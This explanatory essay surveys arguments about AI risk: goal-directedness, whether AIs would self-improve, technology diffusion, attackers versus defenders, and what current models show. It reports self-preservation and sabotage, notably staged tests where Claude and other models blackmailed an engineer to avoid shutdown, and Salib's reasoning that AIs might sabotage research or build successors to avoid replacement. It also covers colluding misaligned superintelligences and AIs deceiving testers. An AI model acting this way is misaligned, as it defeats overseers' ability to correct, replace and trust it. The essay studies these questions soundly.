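The complaint is fair when somebody offers the thesis as the whole case. Under the thesis, an AI could in principle have almost any goal, but developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and nearly all developers want to survive. To argue that an AI probably would have dangerous goals, and not just that it could, a worrier needs evidence about how training shapes goals. Many worriers offer some, including misbehavior by today's models.

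The thesis is still a good answer to someone who thinks a superintelligence is bound to be wise. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that people sometimes become kinder as they learn more, but that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined might not. This example shows that kindness isn't guaranteed, but not how common it would be.

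Katja Grace finds a different ambiguity in the term "goal-directed" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the worriers' argument without claiming that nobody can fill them. Worriers expect companies to build goal-directed AI because it is useful. They also expect goal-directed AI to try to control everything, because control helps with almost any goal. Grace doubts that "goal-directed" means the same thing in both expectations.

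The second makes sense for a utility maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. For an action a with possible outcomes o, that is:

EU(a) = sum over all o of P(o | a) × U(o)

P is the system's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is how much it values that outcome. If another power station would raise the total even slightly, such a system has a reason to seize one. But customers mostly want something that reliably does a job. Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do it, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded. She places a thermostat at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

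Worriers reply that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a maximizer. Grace agrees that there is some pressure to do this but doubts that it always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successes, but nobody knows how fast the process would go or how far it has to go before it becomes dangerous. Customers may also avoid maximizers if they are hard to control, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

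This is a good objection to arguing directly from "companies will want agents" to "agents will want everything". But her tidy robot is not a superhuman AI, which she defines as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A system that has to solve unsolved problems must look for methods nobody foresaw, and a fixed list of rules can't do that. So a skeptic who uses her example must also assume the same level of ability throughout the argument.

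Grace sketched one future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, as image generators do, and agents stayed a small part of the economy. That sketch is now out of date, because millions of software developers use agents every day, as Cal Newport noted. Another of her futures is still possible. In it, AI systems make strategic plans to maximize Walmart's profits but never try to take over the world, because they weren't made to behave that way.

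### Would a clever AI refuse to improve itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". Worriers usually add that such a machine would want to. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," because being smarter helps with almost anything.

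The law professor Peter Salib accepts the standard reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI, but argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that they apply equally to an AI thinking of building one. If worriers can see the danger, a machine clever enough to design its own successor should see it too. (When Salib writes that an AI "fears" or "wants" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.) The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He finds that under certain designs a paperclip AI may hold back from developing more power, because it would face the same control problem that humans face with AI.

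In Salib's main example, humans train an AI to make paperclips by rewarding it for each one. Training rewards anything that goes along with making paperclips, so the AI comes to value bending metal into that shape. It then trains a successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It does better by the measure of the reward, but it is a disaster for the first AI because it will take metal away from bending and may destroy the first AI as a rival. Salib argues that much the same could happen if the AI retrained itself, because the retrained AI might no longer value bending.

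This worry has some theoretical support. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that when an agent optimizes imperfectly, modifying itself can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. He expects them to arrive in that order because each is harder than the last. Ordinary moviegoers understand the danger, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which would give humans a chance to solve alignment first.

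He thinks that most of the other orders would be good news if they were likely. For example, an AI might solve alignment before it could improve itself, and then nothing would hold it back. But then alignment would probably be easier than improving AI, and since people already know how to improve AI, they should be able to solve alignment soon.

The argument makes clever use of the worriers' own premises, but an AI that sees a danger may still choose to take the risk. Suppose an AI values its present prospects at 1, a more capable successor with the same goals at 10, and any other successor at 0. It should create a successor if the chance of keeping its goals is above 10%. If it also thinks its developers are 80% likely to replace it soon, its present prospects are worth only 0.2, and it should create a successor if that chance is above 2%. Salib mentions that humans will probably stop running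 obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AIs to sabotage human research, but it is also a reason for them to risk creating a successor.

Some improvements may carry little risk. An AI could move to faster computers, or make copies of itself that shut down after a short research project. Salib answers that copies would be competitors to an AI that values metal bent by itself rather than by a copy, that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. These answers are weaker against a modest upgrade on rented machines, which might also help the AI judge whether the next upgrade was safe.

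Another problem is that Salib's brake might work best on the AIs we would most like to see improve. An AI with a simple goal could perhaps check that its successor shared that goal, while an AI with complicated values like ours would have to be more careful, and so might improve last.

The biggest limitation of Salib's argument is that it covers only AIs that decide for themselves. He sets aside narrow, tool-like systems that humans use to improve AI, and he warns that humans could push AI past the human level on their own. This was mostly theoretical when he posted the first version of his paper in May 2023. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw signs that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

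In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a test in which he asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the model, it tried all kinds of changes with some apparent success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and so posed no threat to that AI, so the test can't refute Salib. But it suggests that a company could get much of this work done without the AI ever considering whether a successor would share its goals.

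Worriers don't always agree about how capable the resulting system would be. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. One in between was making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

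Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different outcomes. The first was a stronger version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems more easily but stay mostly in the digital world. The second was an AI that ran factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. The third was an AI that understood the world in terms humans couldn't grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Someone who thinks secure software would be enough is probably picturing the first outcome, and won't reassure a colleague who is picturing the third.

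## What happens when the AI advances and the rest of the world does not?

Conitzer's working group disagreed because its members pictured different AIs. People who agree exactly about what an AI could do can also misunderstand each other, if they imagine it arriving in different worlds. One person pictures today's firms, laws and armies with a much better AI added, while another assumes that the AI has already changed all three.

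It is sometimes reasonable to assume that the rest of the world stays as it is today. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) examines how AI could help companies that grow meat from animal cells. It considers only existing and emerging tools, over about five years, and finds no obvious way for AI to counter hostility from policymakers and consumers. Nobody expects such tools to transform a legislature, so the report can assume that politics stays the same. Someone who supposes that AGI exists needs an argument for assuming this.

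### Is AGI labor or capital?

Steven Byrnes, who criticized both sides of the Munk Debate, argued in a 2025 essay that economics courses make people worse at thinking about AGI. By AGI he meant a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remote-controlled robots that could do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He stressed that no such system existed yet.

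Byrnes's main complaint was about the words "labor" and "capital". Economists count workers as labor and machines as capital, and they tend to class AGI as capital because it isn't human. But a person has to decide what an injection-molding machine will make, while AGI, as Byrnes defines it, could notice an unmet need, start a company and learn the trade. Economists who think of AGI as capital are assuming that people will run it as they run today's machines, which his definition rules out.

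Byrnes's second point was that economists expect markets to settle at an equilibrium price. They teach that there is no fixed "lump of labor", because a growing population keeps finding new things worth doing. They also teach that products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Both principles would apply to AGI. If additional AGIs kept finding profitable work, and each cost less to build than the last, there would always be a reason to build more. Byrnes expects this loop to run faster than anything in economic history. His precedents are humanity, which grew from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion, and cyanobacteria, which can double their numbers in a day using sunlight and common materials.

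Third, he said that economists rely too much on GDP growth to measure change. A cheap new technology could transform daily life without raising GDP much, especially if regulation kept everything else expensive. Finally, a party that is strong enough may do better by killing the other and taking its property than by trading, although economics courses teach that trade benefits both sides. Byrnes thinks economics students learn to stop asking what the AGIs want and who would win a fight, which are questions that people who have only seen films about robots will ask.

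Several readers objected. One pointed out that supply can equal demand at one price today and another tomorrow, and that economists routinely study growing economies. This reader also expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow the loop. Byrnes replied that AGIs would design around any scarce component, since the human brain shows that a computer of that ability needs little more than sugar, water and oxygen. His claim that no equilibrium exists is probably too strong, but his argument requires only very fast growth. Whether growth would be that fast depends on how quickly AGIs could build power stations and chip factories, which we can't infer from the example of the brain.

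Another reader asked who would buy everything the AGIs made. Byrnes answered that AGIs could pursue ambitious projects of their own, as Jeff Bezos does by spending his Amazon fortune on rockets. The reader replied that if every listed company suddenly put its money into rockets, investors would call it a collapse. Byrnes thought this was a dispute about accounting, because if AGIs are multiplying and building things, the world is changing whether or not statisticians count the results as consumption.

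The main objection is that economists don't expect AI to have the abilities Byrnes describes, and that the ones he quoted were discussing narrower systems. If so, they aren't mistaking AGI for a molding machine. Byrnes said he had no quarrel with anyone who thinks AGI would have wild consequences but doesn't expect it soon. He was complaining about economists who reason that such things never happen in economies, so AGI must be impossible. He based this claim about how other people think on conversations and published remarks, and an economics professor among his readers recognized his own colleagues in it. But doubts about superintelligence are common in every academic field, so economics courses may not be to blame.

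This mistake is easy to make, and a definition can fix it. In one exchange, a reader argued that AI couldn't replace labor because LLM-based designs cope badly with the physical world. Byrnes pointed to his definition of AGI, which includes using robots after very little practice. The reader agreed that the objection failed under that definition and apologized for treating "AI" and "AGI" as the same thing.

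### Would a very capable AI have to wait for us?

Byrnes's critics could say that offices, hospitals and factories still have to adopt even a remarkable machine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this into the best-known argument for slow diffusion. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organizations adapt to them.

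History gives this view some support. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy (cited in an IMF article, 2025). Steam also required workers to move into factories, and electricity required manufacturers to redesign their production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, apply the argument to AI far more advanced than today's, and even to AI that improves itself. They say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay in upgrading it.

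The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Its later reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. By its account, 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. An LLM fits easily into existing work because people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

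The reply also says that the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they would adopt new AI with little delay. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

This last step matters most because an AI could change some of the limits that lie outside it. A drug trial has to last long enough for the drug to act on the patients, and a cleverer AI doesn't speed up their metabolism. But if air traffic control is out of date because people have failed to plan, pay for and agree on a replacement, an AI that was superhuman at planning and negotiation might help them succeed. So **anyone who holds a fact fixed needs a reason to think the supposed capability wouldn't change it.** The fact that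 institutions have always been slow is not enough by itself, since they were slow without such an AI.

The AI Futures Project also has to explain how its superintelligence would get through each obstacle, and "influencing bureaucracies" is too brief an explanation. Its figures about doctors also don't show that hospitals would reorganize quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that surveys of doctors count uses such as transcribing dictated notes, and that in 2024 only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

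Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe. They say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that, but by June 2026 Jack Clark saw signs that AI was helping to speed up AI progress.

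### What evidence would favor each side?

Both sides expect AI to have many users, so counting users won't settle their disagreement. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people in the United States reported using generative AI by May 2026. The lab suggests that firms' use of AI in production could be a better sign of its economic value.

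Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50%, software developers' productivity by 26% and customer support staff's by about 15%. Large job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment figures. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it hardly counts against the AI Futures Project, which expects dramatic effects only after AI begins to improve itself.

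A better test would be how long each new generation of models takes to change the way organizations work. If the delay stays about the same while models become much more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about what causes it. If the delay shrinks, particularly because AI rewrites old software and trains the staff, the AI Futures Project has the better case.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a small example that supports both sides. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. This shows how far use can lag behind capability. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, so users no longer had to do it themselves.

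*Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, suggests another test. It explains that in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from real use. If models kept improving at difficult practical work before customers had used them for it, that would favor the AI Futures Project. If they stalled until customers supplied the experience, that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor.

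### Factory farms after AGI

People who campaign for farm animals have had the same argument about a much narrower subject. Some of them hope that AGI will make cultivated meat so good and cheap that factory farming ends. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, an online article from March 2026, lists what else would have to happen. Factories would have to expand enormously, regulators would have to move faster, and politicians would have to reverse bans in places such as Florida and Italy. Consumers would also have to want the product. To show how the odds multiply, the article gives some example figures:

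0.95 (science) × 0.85 (manufacturing) × 0.5 (regulators) × 0.4 (politics) × 0.7 (consumers) ≈ 0.11

The result is low mainly because of the figures for regulators and politics. If AGI raised both to 0.9, the result would be about 0.46, so it matters a great deal whether they describe legislatures now or after AGI. According to the article, farm lobbies are behind the bans, and there is "no obvious mechanism" by which AGI would reverse the politics directly.

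In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) sees no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to still have any force after AGI. He thinks either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the world radically strange, and he finds it implausible that AI could be transformative while factory farming persists. He accuses activists of treating AGI only as a way to speed up research, when it would also be better than they are at campaigning and policy. He expects that even if AI stopped at the level of a 99th-percentile human, cheap copies of it would put nearly everyone out of work.

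The article's author had assumed AI that ranges from competent to expert across many fields, and had warned that most of the conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after. The author had also explained that assuming today's institutions would stay the same made it possible to say something useful. Dickens replied that declining to make a prediction is reasonable when the future is very uncertain, but that predicting no change "is still a prediction". He is right about that. The author then defended the prediction by suggesting that institutions may be "sticky" for a while because people insist on having humans make the final decisions.

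Dickens is less convincing when he treats the collapse of present politics as the default. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) make the general complaint in *AI as Social Technology* that people who write about AGI treat it like the alchemists' universal solvent, as if human institutions would simply dissolve in it. One of Dickens's readers made a similar point about technology, saying that somebody in 1965 might have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the moon.

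Another reader argued that if the future is that strange, activists can do little about it now, so they should plan for worlds that stay fairly normal. This can be a sensible choice, but it changes the assumption about how capable AI will be. Vaintrob and West observe in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that it may amount to betting that advanced AI is further off or won't be very transformative. A charity that makes this bet shouldn't present its plan as a plan for AGI.

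*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another online essay, gives the best defense of the idea that factory farming could survive, and it doesn't rely on slow regulators. It supposes that AI brings enormous wealth and that cultivated meat works, but argues that automation would make ordinary meat cheap too. If a year's supply of one kind cost $10 and the other $10.25, consumers in a rich society would buy whichever they preferred, and many people now prefer food that seems natural. An AI that served human wishes might therefore give them ordinary meat.

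This argument follows the rule because it gives a reason why a present fact, people's taste in food, could stay the same even if AI became far more capable. Its main condition, that humans as we know them continue to exist, is also explicit. One critic attacked that condition with the example of a mining company on Venus, which would send robots. Robots don't eat meat, so nobody would need farms there. The critic admitted that politics could interfere, as when American ports had to pay dockworkers to do nothing after machines took over their jobs.

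### Attackers with AI and defenders without it

People who worry about AI can hold the world fixed too, usually by letting an attacker or a misaligned AI grow stronger while its opponents stay as they are. In the worse ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI wins the trust of the government and the company that built it, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029.

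Buterin asks what everyone else would have by the time such AI arrives, mostly setting aside when that will be and whether the AI would be dangerous by default. A world with that much medical progress should also have better air filtering, rapid detection of new diseases and stronger protection against infection. Developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it, and people could have their own AIs to warn them about manipulation. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install some sensors and filters. He thinks a good chance of failure might deter an AI from attacking, though he doesn't promise that humans would win.

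Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's authors, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he sees no contradiction, because nearly all the AIs making these advances would belong to the leading American and Chinese projects and would share misaligned goals. Rival companies would have merged with the leaders or gone out of business. This would explain why the defenders fall behind, but Kokotajlo says that, as far as he recalls, he and his coauthors didn't spell it out in the scenario. Readers could therefore fairly suspect that they had forgotten about the defenders. He also concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario.

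Abram Demski supported his reason, arguing that if the same coalition of AIs developed every defensive technology, they could leave out the crucial ones or build them badly. Tom Davidson answered that the company's staff could ask human experts for their own list of promising defenses and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on which omissions were suspicious. He also feared that a loyal AI six months behind the leader would lose, while Davidson thought six months mattered little if an attacker needed years to build factories and robots.

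Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason, based on how people behave now. He asked why, before chatbots began to bring on psychosis, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it, and noted that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down risky virus research. These examples are relevant to a future with more advanced AI because their cause could last. People often put off paying for protection until after a disaster, and they could still do so with far better tools. The argument is weaker if AI makes protection so cheap that hardly anyone has to decide to pay for it.

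Buterin also holds something fixed, since he assumes the defenders have an AI that is nearly as strong as the attacker and loyal to them. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might prefer to betray the others and make a deal with humans, who can offer contracts backed by courts. Finnveden liked the idea of such deals but thought humans would probably fail to offer enough.

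A second example comes from the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that people can keep AI under control by auditing and monitoring it and by strengthening the systems that a misused AI would attack. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to relying on https, the standard encryption for websites, against the Mossad.

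In the comparison, the attacker has superintelligence but the defender has only a web browser. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that people would invent new methods of control as AI advanced, and their later guide says that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. But the reply also gives a reason to expect defenses to fail. In ordinary computer security, you know that your spam filter isn't plotting against you. If your best defensive tools were themselves superintelligent, you might not know whether they were plotting against you, and you would have to worry about loyalty as a spy agency does.

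This reason applies only at the capability level the AI Futures Project has in mind. The project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never went much further. Defenders facing a superintelligence could still try to rely on weaker, thoroughly tested AIs. They would then need to know how far a defender can lag behind the attacker and still hold out, and Davidson and Kokotajlo could not agree on that.

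## What does the behavior of today's systems show about more capable ones?

Guarding a superintelligence with weaker, thoroughly tested AIs requires assuming that the tests show how those AIs would behave in a real emergency. Predicting a future AI's behavior from tests of a current one requires a bigger assumption, because the two are different systems. Thane Ruthenis argued in December 2023 that people have almost no basis for that bigger assumption, and his critics replied that he was ignoring good evidence.

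### One word, two kinds of system

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis says that theorists who expect alignment to be very hard are thinking of agents that understand the world and plan in it as people do, but with far more processing power and different values. Researchers who find alignment fairly easy are thinking of whatever today's training methods produce. People call both "AI", but they also used that word for the hand-written opponents in 2000s shooting games, and nobody would study those to learn how an LLM works.

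Ruthenis didn't dispute the researchers' findings. He thought developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger, using the training methods of 2023, without any danger of extinction. He worried that a researcher might later make a premise shift in the laboratory, rather than in a debate. She would correctly conclude that current AI is safe, then remove one of its limitations without noticing that its safety depended on that limitation. She would go on thinking of the altered system as "just an LLM with some scaffolding and a tiny tweak".

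A reviewer of the essay agreed that a fact about one AI system need not hold for another, but thought Ruthenis overstated his case. One problem was that nobody knows exactly what counts as an LLM, or how much further training a model can have before Ruthenis's assurance that LLMs are safe no longer applies. This now matters in practice because companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Someone who agreed with Ruthenis in 2023 could now say either that today's models are LLMs and therefore safe, or that reinforcement learning was the tweak he warned about.

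The reviewer also thought AI that does well at so many different tasks probably has something important in common with the human brain, and so must provide some evidence. But they warned against concluding that alignment is easy because it has mostly worked so far. They thought no existing system was in the scenario that worries people, where an AI has a complicated goal, faces situations that developers can't rehearse in simulation, and is capable enough to make a catastrophic mistake.

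Other critics objected to the sharp line Ruthenis drew between AGI and everything else. One wrote that people should ask how much dangerous goal-seeking a system needs to reach a given level of ability. Any AI as useful as an LLM might have had to be as willful as a chimpanzee, which cooperates mainly for treats. Instead, people can get an LLM to summarize a novel just by asking.

This critic imagined people who fear an alien invasion, capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee, and make it as obliging as an LLM. The critic argued that this would surely be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis answered with a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city. The puppy grows up loyal, but the city's dictator may still be planning to clear the tribe off its land. The critic replied that the puppy's loyalty would offer little reassurance because a puppy can't do intellectual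 work, whereas LLMs do a lot of it and people can still steer them.

The critic then put a number on the evidence, and the disagreement turned out to be smaller than the essay's title suggests. The critic was considering whether AI could greatly speed up science without having dangerous goals of its own, and thought that the behavior of LLMs favored "yes" by between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Bayes' rule says how far that should move somebody:

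odds afterward = odds before × likelihood ratio

A person who started at 50% would move to 60% or 67%. "Nearly no data" means a ratio close to 1, which would leave her near 50%. None of these figures justifies much confidence either way.

Another critic agreed that the absence of catastrophes from ordinary chatbots is weak evidence, but expected careful experiments, such as training a model to have a flaw and then studying it, to provide much stronger evidence. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

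### Changes in kind, and findings that survive them

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defended a version of each position in a pair of essays. The first, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), argued that adding more of something can produce a new kind of behavior. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction.

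One of his examples from AI is "grokking". Researchers trained a small network on simple mathematical problems. After 1,000 training steps it got every practice problem right and almost every new problem wrong, so it seemed only to have memorized the answers. They kept training it, and after about 100,000 steps its score on new problems suddenly rose. By a million steps it was nearly perfect. Anyone who had studied the network only at 1,000 steps would have badly underestimated what it could learn.

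Steinhardt counted major breaks in AI trends around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that they were becoming more frequent. This trend is a problem for people who forecast AI by extending trends.

Steinhardt argued in a companion essay that many findings survive such breaks. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network. Networks later gained new abilities, including learning a task from a few examples, but every network he knew of could still be fooled this way, and the same partial remedy worked on all of them. Four years after Steinhardt's essay, and after a second large increase in ability, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, still listed this weakness among the unsolved problems in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026).

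Steinhardt also pointed to biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms, but many of the findings turned out to apply to humans. He thought that some mechanism makes findings carry over, but that people often recognize it only afterward. If so, the mechanism test is harder to apply in advance than it looks.

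One reader thought the comparison made AI researchers' position look better than it is, because the biologists already knew a lot about humans. Aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

The two essays are compatible because they are mostly about different properties. The first describes sudden changes that are largely gains in ability, while the second describes lasting findings about how networks learn and fail. So the things today's models can't do yet are usually a worse guide to future models than the ways models with similar training tend to fail. Steinhardt made an exception for an AI that is much smarter than the researchers and already deceiving them. He thought measurements of such a system would be worthless, and that people should use the evidence they can get now to avoid training one.

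### Is it fair to count only the bad behavior?

Skeptics complain that worriers dismiss a model's good behavior by saying the model is too weak to do anything else, but cite misbehavior as a warning about superintelligence.

Some unevenness is legitimate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has aims that would be dangerous in a much more capable system. Before the test, she thinks safe and dangerous aims are equally likely. She expects a model with safe aims to behave well in the test 98% of the time. She expects a model with dangerous aims to behave well 90% of the time, because it would usually be too weak or too cautious to act on those aims.

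| What the model does | Chance if its aims are safe | Chance if its aims are dangerous | Her new estimate that they are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | 98% | 90% | 48% |
| Behaves badly | 2% | 10% | 83% |

She is right to change her estimate much more after one bad result than after one good result, but the good result must still make her somewhat less worried. If she planned to go up to 83% after bad behavior and stay at 50% after good behavior, she would expect, before running the test, to end up more worried on average, so she should be more worried already.

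Small amounts of reassurance also add up, so after 20 good results her estimate should fall to about 15%, provided that the tests are independent. They wouldn't be independent if a model with dangerous aims could recognize all 20 as tests, because it would pass each one for the same reason. The later results would then add almost no reassurance.

The best justification for discounting good behavior is that testers have to judge an AI from safe situations. They can't responsibly create what *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI really could succeed in going rogue. Similarly, a manager who watches a cashier leave the money alone hasn't found out whether the cashier would also leave it alone at night, unwatched. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can practice only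 on AIs too weak to take over, and that what they learn must then work the first time on one that is strong enough to.

Uneven treatment of the evidence is unjustified when someone worried about AI accepts bad behavior at face value without asking what caused it. The best-known example comes from tests in which Claude and other models, acting as agents in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (reprinted in Willison, 2026).

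A staged test can disprove the claim that a model would never misbehave in a particular way. But whether a more capable model would do the same depends on why the tested model did it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't cover an AI acting on its own. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

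If that explanation is right, the blackmail came partly from a gap that developers could fill. The blackmail would then be weak evidence about a superintelligence, for the same kind of reason that a polite chatbot's behavior is weak evidence.

People who worry about future AI also have to say which behavior would have counted against their view. The reviewer of Ruthenis's essay wrote that the theories that predict catastrophe also predict roughly the alignment seen in current systems. If so, that alignment can't refute them. But in another online discussion, a critic argued that some of these theories had made a different prediction, because if human goals are very hard to specify, it should have been hard to get GPT-4 to help people in the way they intended. A second participant said that in 2019 he had thought this might take a lot more research than it did. A third said he would have predicted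 GPT-4's behavior correctly if someone had described its training to him in 2019. Nobody had written down a forecast, so the others couldn't check his claim.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a better example of how to weigh such evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried. At the beginning of 2024 he had put probabilities on three ways that training might produce a catastrophically misaligned AI:

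| Possible cause | His estimate in early 2024 | What he said in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up text prediction is enough by itself | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5%, because much larger models had stayed predictors |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | It had happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers had done little such training |

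Hubinger counted good behavior as evidence where it tested his theory. He gave it little weight in the last row because developers had not yet done much of the training he feared, so the models' good behavior was not yet much of a test. A skeptic can dispute his numbers but can also see what evidence would change them. If developers trained models to run businesses for months at a time and the models still didn't seek power, Hubinger would have to lower the last estimate too.

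### Does good behavior spread beyond the training?

Kutasov and colleagues directly tested whether training in one kind of situation improves behavior in another. They used three fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Its initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have read about it.

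The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations and trained the model on them, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The most interesting result came from a dataset that looked quite different, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The AI faces no temptation and takes no action. Training on this advice also reduced misbehavior to about 1%, using 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The resulting model did best on a broader automated audit of its behavior.

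The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

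These results count against the strongest reading of "nearly no data". Researchers changed one thing, measured its effect in a quite different setting, and found that a model's reasons can carry over better than examples of correct behavior. Ruthenis could answer that the experiments used only Claude models of modest size. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

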